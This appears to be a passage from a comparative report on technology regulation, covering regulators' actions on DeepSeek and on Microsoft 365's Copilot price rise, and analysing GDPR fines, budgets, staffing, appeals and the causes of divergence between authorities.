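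DeepSeek's conduct mattered too. An authority cannot accept promises from a company that denies being subject to the law. The Garante was not opposed to negotiating, since it had settled with OpenAI in April 2023 on conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. But DeepSeek's cooperation with AGCM may have been as much a result of what AGCM wanted as a cause of the mild outcome, because adding a line of text below a chat window costs a company almost nothing.

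South Korea is a better test of cooperation, because the complaint there was about privacy. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and, on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission, withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using it. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent, including the text of their prompts. By then the company had stopped sending the prompts, and the commission recommended that it delete those already transferred. The app returned to the stores on 28 April.

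The Italian and Korean authorities were dealing with similar faults in the same product during the same month. Korea's law differs from the GDPR, but the difference in DeepSeek's behavior stands out more. It is not clear why the company cooperated in Seoul and refused in Rome. It may have learned from the Italian ban two weeks earlier.

### Berlin's route through the app stores

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, applied the same law as the Garante but acted through the app stores. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act's notice procedure.

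A notice of this kind requires the store to examine the report and make a decision, but not to remove the app, so Berlin's measure is legally weaker than the Italian ban. But Apple and Google, unlike DeepSeek, have offices, revenue and lawyers in Europe. Sweden's authority had used similar reasoning when it fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. The drawbacks are that a private company decides whether DeepSeek broke privacy law, and that the website stays available even if the app is removed.

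Many other governments left the public free to use DeepSeek. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices in February 2025, but those bans protect government information and are not a verdict on the privacy of ordinary users. The United States had no general federal privacy law under which a regulator could have made the Garante's findings. In Europe, the parallel investigations of DeepSeek were still open after the Rome court's judgment on ChatGPT, so the lack of a verdict may reflect slowness more than approval.

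### Privacy law or geopolitics?

DeepSeek's nationality could have influenced all this. Its sudden success caused alarm in many capitals about Chinese technology, and the Garante acted two days after its first letter. In the order's weakest passage, the Garante treated storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules without analysing who might gain access to the data or how.

The Italian authorities' record suggests that AGCM did not single out DeepSeek for being Chinese. The Garante had temporarily banned ChatGPT ten days after a data leak and had blocked Replika, an American companion chatbot. AGCM brought the same complaint about hallucinations against Mistral, a French company, and the Turkish operator of Nova AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. All three cases, including DeepSeek's, ended in commitments. Mistral's case opened on 3 June 2025, and the company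 first offered commitments within eight weeks, according to AGCM. None of the three companies was American, but ChatGPT already had a short warning below its chat window that it can make mistakes.

Law and geopolitics are hard to separate when data is transferred abroad, because the GDPR requires an exporter to consider what a foreign state can do with the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. A European regulator that worries about Chinese intelligence agencies is therefore raising a concern that EU law also applies to an ally. Geopolitics probably explains some of the attention DeepSeek received and some of how quickly regulators acted. But it isn't needed to explain the ban, since a company of any nationality that denied the GDPR applied and had no EU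 representative would have been an easy target.

### Australia's case against Microsoft

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. It tried the change in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand before extending it worldwide in January 2025, according to Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says*.

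The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45 per cent, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of the Family plan rose 29 per cent, from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft emailed roughly 2.7 million Australians with automatic renewal about the increase. Seven days before each renewal, it emailed them again to say that the new price would apply unless they cancelled.

Subscribers could also keep their old features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a plan called Classic. Neither the emails nor the blog post announcing the change mentioned this plan. The offer appeared only after a customer opened the account page, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) learned of the plan from consumers' reports and discussions on forums such as Reddit, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions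 of Australians*.

On 27 October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025) alleges three misrepresentations: that subscribers had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay more, and that their only other choice was to cancel. The regulator also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan because it knew many customers were sceptical of Copilot. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said the case was about disclosure, not the price rise itself, according to The Nightly's *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia*.

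The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained from it or, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30 per cent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the breach. Three times the benefit could easily exceed A$50 million. The smallest annual increase was A$40. If about 16 per cent of the 2.7 million subscribers paid it for one year when they would otherwise have chosen Classic, Microsoft gained about A$17 million, and three times that is more than A$50 million. The court may still set a penalty far below the maximum.

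The ACCC also has an interest in competition. A 2026 paper published by the OECD uses the lawsuit as a case study of how conduct that distorts consumers' choices can make it harder for other businesses to compete. A customer already paying for Copilot has less reason to try a rival's assistant.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft has filed its defence, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft does not dispute the price increases, the wording of the emails or the absence of any mention of Classic, but it does dispute what these facts mean.

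Microsoft describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary product for subscribers about to leave that would receive no new AI features. On this view, Microsoft had no more duty to advertise Classic than a telephone company has to advertise the discount it keeps for customers who threaten to switch. Microsoft also argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so adding Copilot was an ordinary improvement. It points to the subscription-management links in its emails and to articles it published in January 2025 that mentioned Classic. Finally, it contends that its Australian subsidiary only resold the product and should not be liable for emails that the American parent wrote.

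Microsoft's best argument is the comparison with a retention discount, but a telephone company's discount is a concession on the normal price. Classic gave customers the product they already had at the price they were already paying, and the emails that left it out were meant to explain their options. Maddocks considers the defence difficult for a similar reason, because Australian courts look at the overall impression on an ordinary reader, who would have seen two choices. The January articles help Microsoft more with customers who renewed later, and then only if those customers would have found them.

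Microsoft changed course before the judgment, emailing Australian subscribers within days of the lawsuit to offer them the Classic plan with a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

### New Zealand's letter

Microsoft did the same thing in New Zealand, where the annual Family plan rose from NZ$179 to NZ$229. In November 2024 the advocacy group Consumer NZ explained how to avoid the increase, and in January 2025 it complained formally to the Commerce Commission, the country's consumer regulator. In April the commission replied that it had written to Microsoft, "reminding them of their obligations under the Fair Trading Act", and did not intend to investigate further at that stage (Gelling, 2025, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*). Reports from Consumer NZ's members suggested that Microsoft's communications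 did not change after the letter.

interest.co.nz's *Refund and apology for Kiwi Microsoft 365 subscribers* calls this a warning letter. The commission's public register, Commerce Commission's *Case register*, distinguishes warnings from letters of compliance advice, and a reminder of a company's obligations sounds closer to advice.

The two cases are unusually easy to compare. They involved the same company, product and hidden plan, and New Zealand's ban on misleading conduct is modelled on Australia's. Both regulators have to go to court for a ruling that a company broke the law. Consumer NZ had also assembled the evidence. Differences in legal doctrine or procedure therefore don't explain why one regulator sued and the other wrote a letter.

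The commission has not explained its choice in any detail. In general it considers whether it has reason to suspect a breach, along with its enforcement criteria and priorities, according to the Commerce Commission's *Official Information Act request 25.101* (2025). It received 11,569 concerns from the public in the year to March 2025 and can investigate only a fraction of them. The likely penalties were also much smaller than in Australia, since a company convicted of a false representation in New Zealand then faced a fine of at most NZ$600,000 for each offence. A regulator with limited money might reasonably doubt that a long case against Microsoft was worth bringing.

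Microsoft (2025) apologised to New Zealanders anyway on 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC sued, and offered to move them to Classic and refund the difference on renewals after 30 November 2024. It admitted that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. The commission's letter had led to no visible change in about six months, so the lawsuit in Sydney is the most plausible cause of the offer. Meta, by contrast, had limited its concessions on WhatsApp to the countries whose authorities ordered them. Microsoft may have thought it would look bad to refuse New Zealanders what it was giving Australians, or it may have feared a second case.

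### Italy, Britain and the United States

European authorities followed several months later.

| Place | What the authority did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The ACCC sued on 27 October 2025 | Defence filed, no judgment |
| New Zealand | The Commerce Commission sent a letter in April 2025 | No investigation announced |
| Italy | AGCM announced an investigation on 26 June 2026 | Open |
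| Britain | The CMA opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 | Gathering evidence, with an update due by the end of the year |
| United States | No public case by a federal or state agency | Private lawyers are recruiting claimants |

AGCM's suspicions go somewhat further than the ACCC's. It thinks Microsoft gave out the information in fragments and may not have made clear that it had added Copilot and another AI tool, Designer, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into the “Microsoft 365” subscription price* (2026). Microsoft also moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew. AGCM says this could be an "aggressive" practice, meaning one that improperly limits people's freedom to choose. Microsoft said it would cooperate, according to Calatayud's *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*. The European Commission does not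 appear to have coordinated a joint action by national authorities.

Britain's CMA, which enforces consumer law as well as reviewing mergers, is investigating whether Microsoft told customers enough before renewal about the available plans and the difference in price, which is about £25 a year for the Personal plan. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* describes the case as one of the first to apply British consumer law to the rollout of AI products. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), describes an investigation under Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the older procedure in which the CMA must ask a court for an order. The reference may be left over from a standard privacy notice, or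 it may reflect the fact that Microsoft's changes began in January 2025, before the new powers took effect. If the older law governs the main conduct, the CMA's powers in this case are closer to the ACCC's than to AGCM's.

American agencies could have acted, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive practices. They have taken no public action, which in practice amounts to a verdict, but they have published no reasoning to show whether they thought Microsoft's notices adequate or had other priorities. Private lawyers have stepped in, and the recruitment page *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration* invites subscribers to join a mass arbitration, in which many people bring individual claims at once before private arbitrators. This can win money for those who sign up, but it does not produce a public ruling or an order protecting everyone else. Regulators in Singapore, Malaysia,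 Taiwan and Thailand, where Microsoft also raised prices early, also do not appear to have announced cases.

### Deciding a case or suing over it

The AGCM can find a breach, fine a company or accept its promises without asking a judge first. The ACCC can also accept promises itself, but it must persuade a court to find a breach or impose a fine.

| | AGCM and DeepSeek | ACCC and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
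| Who can find a breach | The authority, subject to appeal | The Federal Court |
| Progress | Binding commitments after 258 days | No judgment after 13 months |
| What users received | Clearer warnings | Refund offers, which Microsoft made before any ruling |
| What other companies learn | What kind of warning AGCM will accept | When silence about a cheaper plan is misleading, if the case reaches judgment |

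Court cases are slow. The ACCC sued the supermarket chain Woolworths in September 2024, and the Federal Court of Australia ruled on 4 December 2026 that a discount ticket had misled shoppers (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd*, 2026). At that pace, a ruling on Microsoft would come around the end of 2027, before any appeal.

The need to sue also affects which cases an authority opens. AGCM could open three investigations into a line of text below a chat window because each cost little and would probably end in negotiation. An authority that must prepare every contested case for trial is likely to skip such matters and save its money for conduct that affects millions of people and carries a large penalty. New Zealand's and Australia's decisions fit this pattern.

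The enforcement models differ less once a case is under way. Regulators that must sue can also negotiate, and New Zealand's register includes cases that ended with enforceable undertakings, which are promises a court can enforce. A lawsuit can also lead to concessions long before trial, as Microsoft's refunds show. Microsoft gave the refunds without a settlement, so the ACCC kept its chance of a ruling and a penalty. AGCM obtained commitments from DeepSeek faster, but gave up the chance to establish whether the old notice was unlawful.

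The two cases are too different for a firm judgment on which model serves consumers better. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so AGCM had no overpayments to recover, and agreeing to a warning costs a company much less than refunding a large part of 2.7 million subscribers. The Italian investigation of Microsoft should allow a fairer comparison, because it concerns the same price rise. AGCM can normally fine a company no more than €10 million for an unfair commercial practice, a small sum for Microsoft. If it nevertheless obtains refunds for Italians before the Federal Court rules, the model that lets an authority negotiate its own result will have the advantage.

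## Staff, budgets and caseloads

A lack of staff could explain almost any decision not to act, including the New Zealand Commerce Commission's choice to write to Microsoft instead of suing, so a single case seldom tests that explanation. The GDPR allows a wider comparison, because authorities in 30 countries apply the same law and publish annual reports. If resources largely decided verdicts, better-staffed authorities would probably fine more often, and an authority would fine more as its budget grew. The figures give little support to either expectation, though they suggest that a shortage of staff slows cases.

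### How often a case ends in a fine

Between 2018 and 2023, an average of 1.3 per cent of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates this from EDPB statistics, counting both complaints and investigations that the authorities started themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84 per cent, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19 per cent. Ireland fined in 0.26 per cent of cases, France in 0.10 per cent and the Netherlands in 0.03 per cent. A small budget does not explain why the Dutch rate was the lowest, since the Dutch authority had almost €37 million in 2023, more than Ireland's authority received in 2025.

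These rates are a poor basis for ranking countries, because authorities have counted cases differently. For example, in 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission recorded 16,160 new cases, but that number includes requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process. It fined four organisations, which is about 0.025 per cent of cases or 0.12 per cent of complaints. The EDPB has started a project to align the authorities' statistics.

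Many complaints also seem poorly suited to fines. In Ireland, 42 per cent concern requests to see one's own data, and the regulator finds that most of these arise from another problem, such as a dispute with an employer or poor customer service. noyb replies that an unanswered request is an obvious breach, which an authority could punish as routinely as the police punish speeding. Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022, while its privacy authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines. Speeding is easier to prove, because cameras record it. But Spain's ratio of fines to complaints, 2.5 per cent, was still far above Ireland's, and a difference that large probably reflects the regulators' choices as well as how they count cases.

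### Two countries, nearly 90 per cent of the money

European authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to the EDPB. PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026) puts Ireland's share at €530,773,000. Almost all of that was a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China, which made up 46 per cent of the European total. France imposed most of the rest, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

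| Authority | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 organisations | €530,773,000 | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486 million | €5.8 million |
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,284 |
| Portugal | 2 | €47,000 | €23,500 |

(The French authority's own report has 78 fines, according to MLex's *French privacy watchdog reports €486.8m in fines in 2025*, so even a simple count depends on who is counting.)

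Slovakia issued 542 fines, the most of any country in the table, but ranked among the lowest by value. Its fines together came to less than the €550,000 that Ireland imposed on one government department.

### Ireland and Portugal

The Irish figures below come from the Data Protection Commission's annual report. The Portuguese ones come from PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026), which summarises the Portuguese authority's activity report.

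| 2025 | Ireland | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 295 | 36 |
| Budget | €29.12 million | €3.75 million |
| New cases | 16,160 | 3,201 |
| Formal proceedings | 87 inquiries open at the end of the year | 88 offence proceedings opened during the year |
| Organisations fined | 4 | 2 |
| Total fines | €530,773,000 | €47,000 |

Ireland had about eight times Portugal's staff and budget and fined two more organisations. Its fines were worth far more in total, mainly because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Excluding TikTok, Ireland's fines came to €773,000. Since 2018 Ireland has been the lead authority for 1,927 of the 2,189 cross-border complaints it has received. Portugal was the lead authority in 16 cases in 2025.

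Portugal's authority doubled its inspections to 244, issued 254 warnings and adopted 480 decisions on data breaches, in which it recommended security measures instead of fining anyone. But it had trouble finishing offence proceedings. It blamed complicated procedures that are still paper-based and a shortage of staff, especially people who know how to run such proceedings. Defendants must send in originals and duplicates of each document, which officials scan and return. The law also leaves it unclear which court hears an appeal, and unlike Portugal's competition authority, the authority has no right to take part in court cases about its own fines.

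Money was probably not the immediate obstacle, because the CNPD spent only €2.57 million of its initial €3.75 million budget. It had more trouble with hiring, recruiting 19 people during the year and losing 11. In its *Plano Anual de Atividades para o Ano de 2025* (2024), the authority had already asked for a law that would let it offer recruits competitive terms. It also listed more effective sanctions as a goal, but said full progress depended on parliament passing new rules on offence proceedings. It sent parliament a draft in September 2025. More staff would help Portugal, but some of the delay would remain until parliament changes the procedure.

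In Ireland, the shortage of staff leads to delay. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board reported a data breach in November 2018, and the Data Protection Commission did not fine it until June 2025. The board accepted every finding and did not oppose the fine in court, so litigation cannot explain the six and a half years. The regulator also opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in October 2019. It completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not produce a draft decision until December 2025. The regulator may have given its staff more important work, but having to set cases aside for that reason is also an effect of the shortage.

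New cases at the Irish regulator rose 45 per cent in 2025, while the number concluded rose 12 per cent and the budget grew by about €1 million. The regulator says many complainants now use AI tools, which make the paperwork longer and sometimes produce invalid requests. Complaints to Luxembourg's data protection commission also rose, by 40 per cent to 846. In Spain they rose 64 per cent, to 30,931, according to teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025*.

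Spain's data protection authority shows that a heavy caseload need not prevent a regulator from fining. It imposed more than €48 million in sanctions in 2025, according to BDO Abogados' *La AEPD en 2025*. PPC Land puts its staff at 189, which would mean about 164 complaints per employee, against about 11 in Ireland. The Spanish staff number may be out of date, because the same comparison gives Ireland only 175 staff, but even with twice as many people, Spain would have about seven times the Irish load per employee. Spanish cases are probably much simpler on average than an inquiry into TikTok, so the ratio does not prove that Spanish officials work harder.

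### Whether bigger budgets bring more fines

noyb argues that authorities lack will rather than money. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 per cent in four years without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 it imposed only €1.98 million. But one year is a weak basis for that argument. In September 2024 the same authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million, about fifteen times its total for the whole of 2023. Ireland's totals are just as erratic. It issued 11 inquiry decisions and €652 million in fines in 2024, according to the press release reproduced by Dissent (2025), in *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report*, and 10 final decisions and €531 million in 2025. A single case settles whether a year looks strict or lenient.

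A handful of decisions against Meta, TikTok and Amazon will determine the result of any statistical model that predicts the value of fines, and having many technology headquarters in a country will appear to matter more than anything about its regulator. Modelling the number of decisions is safer, provided the count separates domestic from cross-border cases and follows each authority over several years. Even then, a link between budgets and fines would not show which caused the other, because a country may raise its regulator's budget when it expects large cases.

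The model would also need to include complainants, because a well-funded one can supply some of the research and persistence that an authority lacks. By noyb's count, its litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that EU authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. noyb has an obvious interest in that figure, but the basic point is sound. Its two biggest cases against Meta ended in almost €1.6 billion in Irish fines only after they went to the EDPB.

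Other authorities can also press a lead authority, though recently they have had less need or less desire to do so. Cross-border cases rose from 350 in 2024 to 414 in 2025, and cooperation procedures from 982 to 1,299, of which 572 led to final decisions. For the second year running, the EDPB had no disputes between authorities to settle, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board takes this as a sign of growing agreement. It may also partly reflect a January 2025 ruling in which the EU's General Court rejected an Irish challenge and held that the Board can order a lead authority to widen an investigation. A lead authority that expects to lose such a dispute has a reason to give way earlier.

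There is less evidence on other kinds of regulator, but it supports the same conclusion. When the Data Protection Commission asked the Irish government for €10 million more, it compared itself with the European Commission's Digital Services Act team, which had 270 staff and a €55 million budget for one law. The Irish office had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Because it was asking for money, the office had reason to choose a comparison that favored its case. Even with its larger budget, the European Commission's team took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

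### Supervision and lawsuits

An authority can also assign extra staff to work that never leads to a fine. Ireland's authority recorded 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, with organisations ranging from technology companies to charities. After the broadcaster RTÉ reported in September that a company was selling precise location data from Irish phones, the regulator identified the company and persuaded it to suspend the use of Irish users' data. That probably protected people sooner than a fine would have, but it does not count in the enforcement statistics.

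noyb doubts that persuasion is enough. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 per cent said that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 per cent said the same of fines on other organisations. These are predictions by people whose jobs become more important when fines are high, and they do not measure what supervision achieves. But the second result matters for a regulator that works in private, because an unpublished recommendation cannot influence anyone else's managers.

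Large fines also take up staff time long after the decision. In April 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok and ordered it to stop transferring data to China unless it complied within six months. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to suspend the orders until the appeal was decided, arguing that compliance would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. The hearing on that request alone took four days. TikTok won the suspension in November, on condition that it told users more about the transfers, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the regulator's appeal against the suspension.

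By December 2025, LinkedIn's challenge to a €310 million fine had not reached the main issues. That month the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions, including how closely a judge may review the regulator's decision and whether a company may introduce new evidence. Meta had tried to have the same questions heard in two of its appeals, but the court refused. Winning such arguments makes an authority's later fines harder to overturn, but lawyers are not opening new cases while they argue them.

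### What Ireland has collected

In December 2024 the Irish regulator said it had collected €19.9 million, or 0.6 per cent, of the €3.26 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines levied* (2024). PPC Land reports that noyb has used the figure as evidence that Ireland has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". By April 2026 the share had fallen to 0.5 per cent, because total fines had reached €4.04 billion and collections had barely increased.

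The regulator replies that it cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, which lists the status of each fine, supports this. Of the 35 entries, 21 are collected, 12 are under appeal and two small ones await a court's confirmation. The 12 under appeal total €4.02 billion, or 99.5 per cent of the total. The Irish Times headline *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) therefore overstates the position, since most of this money is not owed yet.

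Another reason the percentage is a poor measure of enforcement is that every large new fine lowers it. noyb's complaint would be better made about time. WhatsApp was fined €225 million in August 2021, and its appeal was still pending in April 2026. A €17 million fine on Meta makes up 85 per cent of all the money collected. Twitter paid €450,000, and the rest came from banks, councils, hospitals and other mainly Irish organisations. Fines go to the Irish treasury, so the regulator cannot use them to hire staff. The total it has collected since 2020 is less than its budget for one year.

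### The Amazon annulment

Luxembourg's regulator is small, but it is the lead authority for Amazon, which it fined €746 million in July 2021. In March 2026 the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the regulator should also have assessed whether Amazon had been negligent before fining it, according to PPC Land (2026).

More staff might not have saved the fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union made clear only in December 2023, more than two years after the Luxembourg decision, that authorities may fine a company only for intentional or negligent breaches. A cautious team could still have examined the question in 2021, because the GDPR already listed negligence among the factors that affect a fine. noyb's figures imply that Luxembourg imposed about €746.4 million in fines between 2018 and 2023, but less than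 €400,000 without the Amazon fine. The judgment therefore moved Luxembourg from second place in Europe, behind Ireland, to among the lowest.

PPC Land also cites an estimate by the firm Alliance Risk that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018, or nearly 40 per cent. That estimate is too low, because the Irish appeals alone come to €4.02 billion, or 57 per cent of the total, and the annulled Amazon and OpenAI fines raise the share to about two thirds. Companies may still lose many of these appeals, and the Irish courts will rule on most of the disputed amount.

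## Which causes explain which differences

Budgets and staff numbers help explain why cases take years, but explain little about which authorities impose fines. Legal doctrine, the political prominence of an issue and the procedural status of a case each explain only some of the differences between regulators. The most useful guide to the cause of a difference is the stage at which the regulators diverge.

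In the table, a cause counts as the best supported if it differed between the regulators while most other things were the same, and if it fits the timing or the reasons the regulators gave.

| Case | Stage of divergence | Held constant | What varied | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Canada's federal office and British Columbia | Remedy | Company, evidence, publication date | Statute; power to issue orders | Doctrine |
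| ChatGPT: Italy and the authorities that sent files to Ireland | Finding and appeal | GDPR, company, launch period | Whether the authority kept its case after February 2024 | Posture |
| Clearview: EU authorities | Remedy | GDPR, company, finding of a breach | Fines from nothing to €30.5 million | Unclear, mostly each authority's discretion |
| Clearview: Britain (2023) and Australia | Appeal | Company, shared evidence | Test for reaching a foreign company | Doctrine |
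| Grok: Indonesia, Britain and Canada | Remedy and its speed | Product, month, heavy press coverage | Power to block, fine or recommend | Powers |
| WhatsApp: Italy and the European Commission | Speed of the interim order | Meta's terms, EU competition rules | Length of procedure; Italy's existing case | Posture |
| Inflection: Britain and Germany | Opening | Deal, view that it was a merger | Threshold for review | Doctrine |
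| DeepSeek: privacy authorities in Italy and South Korea | Remedy | Company, product, month | DeepSeek's response; privacy statute | Company's behaviour |
| Microsoft 365: Australia and New Zealand | Opening | Price rise, hidden plan, similar laws | Caseload; size of likely penalties | Resources, unconfirmed |
| Training AI on public posts: Ireland's handling of Meta and X | Opening a court case | Authority, GDPR, year | Whether the company paused when asked | Company's behaviour |

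### Doctrine

The federal and British Columbian verdicts on ChatGPT are the best test of whether legal doctrine explains why regulators disagree, because the two offices shared their evidence. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, both found a breach on all seven issues, and all four Canadian authorities found one on five of them. The federal and British Columbian offices disagreed about whether OpenAI's later changes were enough.

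In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the Canadian law professor Scassa (2026) attributes the split to the statutes' wording, as the commissioners do, but she doubts that the federal statute supports the federal verdict. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Canada's federal law has no equivalent, and she argues that the commissioner stretched implied consent to serve the same purpose. If she is right, the wording explains British Columbia's verdict better than the federal one, which also depended on the commissioner's preference for a negotiated result.

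Regulators who apply the same text can still disagree, as the two British tribunals did over Clearview. In AI training, the clearest example is legitimate interest. Wenlong Li and three other legal scholars compared 19 sets of official guidelines from 2020 to 2024, according to PPC Land's *GDPR's AI training legal battle* (2026). All 19 accept legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, but regulators agree less on the more practical questions. They broadly agree that people should be able to opt out, partly agree on what people can reasonably expect companies to do with their data, and differ most over how much data a developer may collect and whether it needs to scrape the web at all. Britain's ICO first played down the need to justify scraping, then later insisted on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing AI training into the GDPR as a legitimate interest,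 which would mainly settle the point on which regulators already agree.

This research seems to conflict with the verdicts, because regulators seldom disagreed about whether Clearview or the early ChatGPT had broken the law. They probably agreed because both cases were easy. Clearview asked nobody's permission, and the Garante found that OpenAI had not identified any legal basis before training its models. A regulator doesn't need a precise standard to rule against either practice. Disagreement should become more common as developers offer opt-out forms, filter their data and write assessments of their interests, because regulators will then have to decide whether those measures are enough.

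### Posture

Several authorities gave up their ChatGPT cases when Ireland became the lead authority, but Italy kept part of its own. All of them were applying the GDPR to the same launch, but only Italy reached a decision, which the Rome court annulled because Italy was the wrong forum. The choice of forum therefore determined whether there would be a verdict. None of the other authorities published a view, so we cannot tell from this comparison what they would have decided.

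Slowness could be the deeper cause, because the Garante would have kept its power if it had reached a decision before 15 February 2024. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma, OpenAI answered the Garante's first questions on 19 May 2023, and the next questions mentioned there are from 6 October, 140 days later. The Garante later took 281 days to get from formal charges to a fine, partly because OpenAI had a right to submit a written defence and attend a hearing. Without the 140-day gap, and at the same pace afterwards, the fine would have come around mid-June 2024, four months too late. More staff might have closed the gap, but the Garante would have needed to work much faster throughout to meet the deadline.

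The WhatsApp orders are a second test, because Italy and the European Commission applied the same ban on abuse of dominance under almost the same conditions for interim measures. The Commission's longer procedure explains most of the 120 days after its first objections. It explains less of the 67 days the Commission spent preparing those objections, more than twice the length of Italy's entire procedure. Italy's head start accounts for some of that difference, and the Commission's habitual reluctance to use interim measures, which no rule requires, probably accounts for some too.

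### Salience

Regulators' responses to Grok are the best test of salience, because regulators in many countries faced heavy press coverage at once and still reached very different verdicts. India reacted strongly but, unlike Indonesia, did not block the chatbot. X told the government that it had blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. According to Jahangir, officials considered this insufficient and warned that X could lose its legal protections.

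Research on the GDPR also finds that regulators in countries with more press coverage of data protection do not tend to take a harsher approach to sanctions. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, later published in a journal as *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR*, surveyed 18 data protection authorities about how widely they supervise and how readily they punish. It also counted articles on data protection in up to four leading newspapers in each country between 2016 and 2020. Because that count measures a country's general interest in privacy over five years, it doesn't show whether a single month's scandal can push a regulator to act, as the Grok case suggests.

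Politics can also matter before any scandal. *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, compares how all 27 member states have implemented four digital laws, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. It concludes that governments fit their enforcement effort to domestic political priorities and sometimes give powers to authorities with little connection to the subject. This influence is harder to see in individual cases because it affects which cases a regulator is equipped to open.

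Politics does not always push regulators towards enforcement. The Cross-Border Data Forum asks whether the current enthusiasm for innovation has made European data protection authorities more cautious. It may have, but the evidence so far is mostly a lack of decisions, which the transfer of cases to Ireland also explains.

### Resources

National statistics, the main test of whether resources explain the differences, show only a weak link between budgets and fines. In the more precise survey of 18 authorities, France, Poland and Britain reported enough money, had many technical experts and supervised widely. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia also said they aimed to supervise widely, although they lacked both money and experts. According to the study, these five investigated and fined less than their stated strategy implied. A shortage of resources may therefore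 have little effect on what an authority aims to do, but more effect on what it carries out.

The source of an authority's funding may matter more than the amount. Bulgaria's authority, which gets part of its budget from fines, described itself as fairly lenient. Yet its investigations equalled 74 per cent of its complaints, and 77 per cent of its enforcement measures were fines. According to a footnote, the authorities in Slovakia and Hamburg also depend on fines, and the three had the highest combined tendency to investigate and to fine. noyb's figures for Slovakia and Bulgaria are consistent with this pattern. However, the study's main analysis lists Slovakia among the authorities whose budgets are not linked to fines, so Bulgaria is the only firm evidence for the pattern.

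Among the individual cases, only the difference between Australia and New Zealand over Microsoft 365 seems to come mainly from resources. Even there, both the caseloads and the likely penalties differed.

### What the company does

Company behavior explains several of the differences. Ireland took X to court over AI training but did not sue Meta, which had paused its plans when asked. X then agreed to stop permanently.

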